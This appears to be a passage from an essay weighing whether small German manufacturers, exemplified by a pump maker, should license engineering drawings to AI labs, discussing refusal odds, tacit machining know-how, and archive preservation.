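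Many owners have not yet considered whether to pool or sell their data. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Deal mit Nvidia* reports that many small and medium-sized German firms lag behind in digitalisation, partly because they fear losing control of their data. A tool that runs inside the firm mostly avoids that problem.

The pump maker can also combine these choices. A non-exclusive licence lets it keep using its drawings and join a pool later, while an exclusive one might rule out the pool. It makes sense to start with in-house use, because the firm can stop at any time and the scanning will be useful whatever it does next. It also makes sense to leave training until later, because it is hard to undo.

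### Whether refusing to sell protects a firm

If the pump maker refuses but its competitors sell, a lab may learn most of the same things from them. The more firms share the knowledge, the less the refusal protects it. Suppose each of the other firms independently has a 10% chance of selling. If *n* firms know something, including the pump maker, the chance that a lab gets it anyway is 1 - 0.9^(*n* - 1).

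| Firms that know it | Chance that a lab gets it although the pump maker refuses |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 3 | 19% |
| Only the pump maker | 0% |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A firm that refuses to sell common knowledge, such as how to dimension a flange, loses a fee and protects almost nothing. Refusal fully protects knowledge that only the firm has, though only from this route. When a few firms share the knowledge, refusal becomes less effective over time. If three firms shared it and each had a 10% chance of selling every year, the chance that at least one of the other two had sold would reach 65% after five years.

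Fear of losing a competitive advantage is a weak reason for a manufacturer to withhold all its drawings, because it could withhold only the ones that advantage depends on. A pump maker, for example, could license the drawings of its ordinary catalogue parts and keep to itself the impeller shape that makes its pumps quieter than competitors' pumps. A lab would presumably pay less for this selection than for the full set.

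Even if every German pump maker joined a pool and sold nothing to American labs, manufacturers in Italy or Japan could still license their own archives, so a pool can't guarantee that common knowledge stays secret. A better argument for pooling is that it could help members improve faster than their competitors.

### What the drawings leave out

A competitor would need more than drawings to copy the firm's products at a profit. Any machinist can read the 12H7 hole specification on the drawing of the example plate. But the drawing doesn't show that the firm's oldest milling machine drifts by 0.01 mm as it warms up, more than half of the 0.018 mm tolerance, or that the operator therefore leaves the critical holes until after the morning break. A competitor with only the drawing may scrap a lot of plates before learning how to make them cheaply.

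Research on how technical skill spreads supports this. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written descriptions alone, and all the successful ones had contact with people who had already built the laser. The lasers were new and hard to get working, so the finding applies less to a steel flange than to the castings, seals and heat treatment of a good pump.

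Huang made a similar point in Berlin when he told Germans that AI "can only augment your capability" (EconoTimes, *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because the same model can augment a competitor's capability too. A competitor with skilled workers and good machines, but no experience with pumps, might need little more than the dimensions and tolerances to make them. Models will probably get better at filling in the ordinary manufacturing steps, but probably not much better at guessing how a particular old machine behaves.

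If most of a firm's know-how is in its workers and machines, licensing the drawings gives away little, but the lab also gets little of the practical knowledge that the sellers advertise. When the broker also asks for inspection reports, machine programs and interviews with the foreman, the archive becomes more valuable, but the owner's fear also becomes more reasonable.

### An archive that earns nothing

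The sellers reply that an unused archive earns nothing and may disappear when the firm closes. This is a serious argument when a firm has no successor. Paper gets damp, old disks fail, and the last person who can open a file from a discontinued CAD program retires. A new owner who only wants the building may shred the drawings.

The risk of losing the drawings is a better reason to scan the archive than to sell it. A scan preserves their contents if a pipe bursts, whether or not a lab ever sees them. Regional business archives, such as the Wirtschaftsarchiv Baden-Württemberg, also preserve the records of closed firms. Neither scanning drawings nor depositing them in an archive brings in money, so a broker that pays for the scanning and leaves the firm a full copy offers something useful apart from the fee.

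Waiting may also cost money. Suppose the pump maker could get €100,000 for its archive today, the fee falls by 30% a year as models improve, and there is a 3% chance each year that the archive is lost to fire or closure. The expected fee a year from now is €100,000 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about €68,000. Nearly all of that drop comes from the falling price. If the price rose because labs ran short of good tolerance tasks, the firm would gain by waiting. German drawings have no public price, so an owner can't tell which is more likely.

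A firm that is about to close has the strongest reason to license, since it has no future sales to protect. Even then, the owner should first ask whether a competitor or former customer wants to buy the designs. A company that plans to keep making the pumps may pay more for drawings that no lab has trained on, and may also hire the people who know how to use them.
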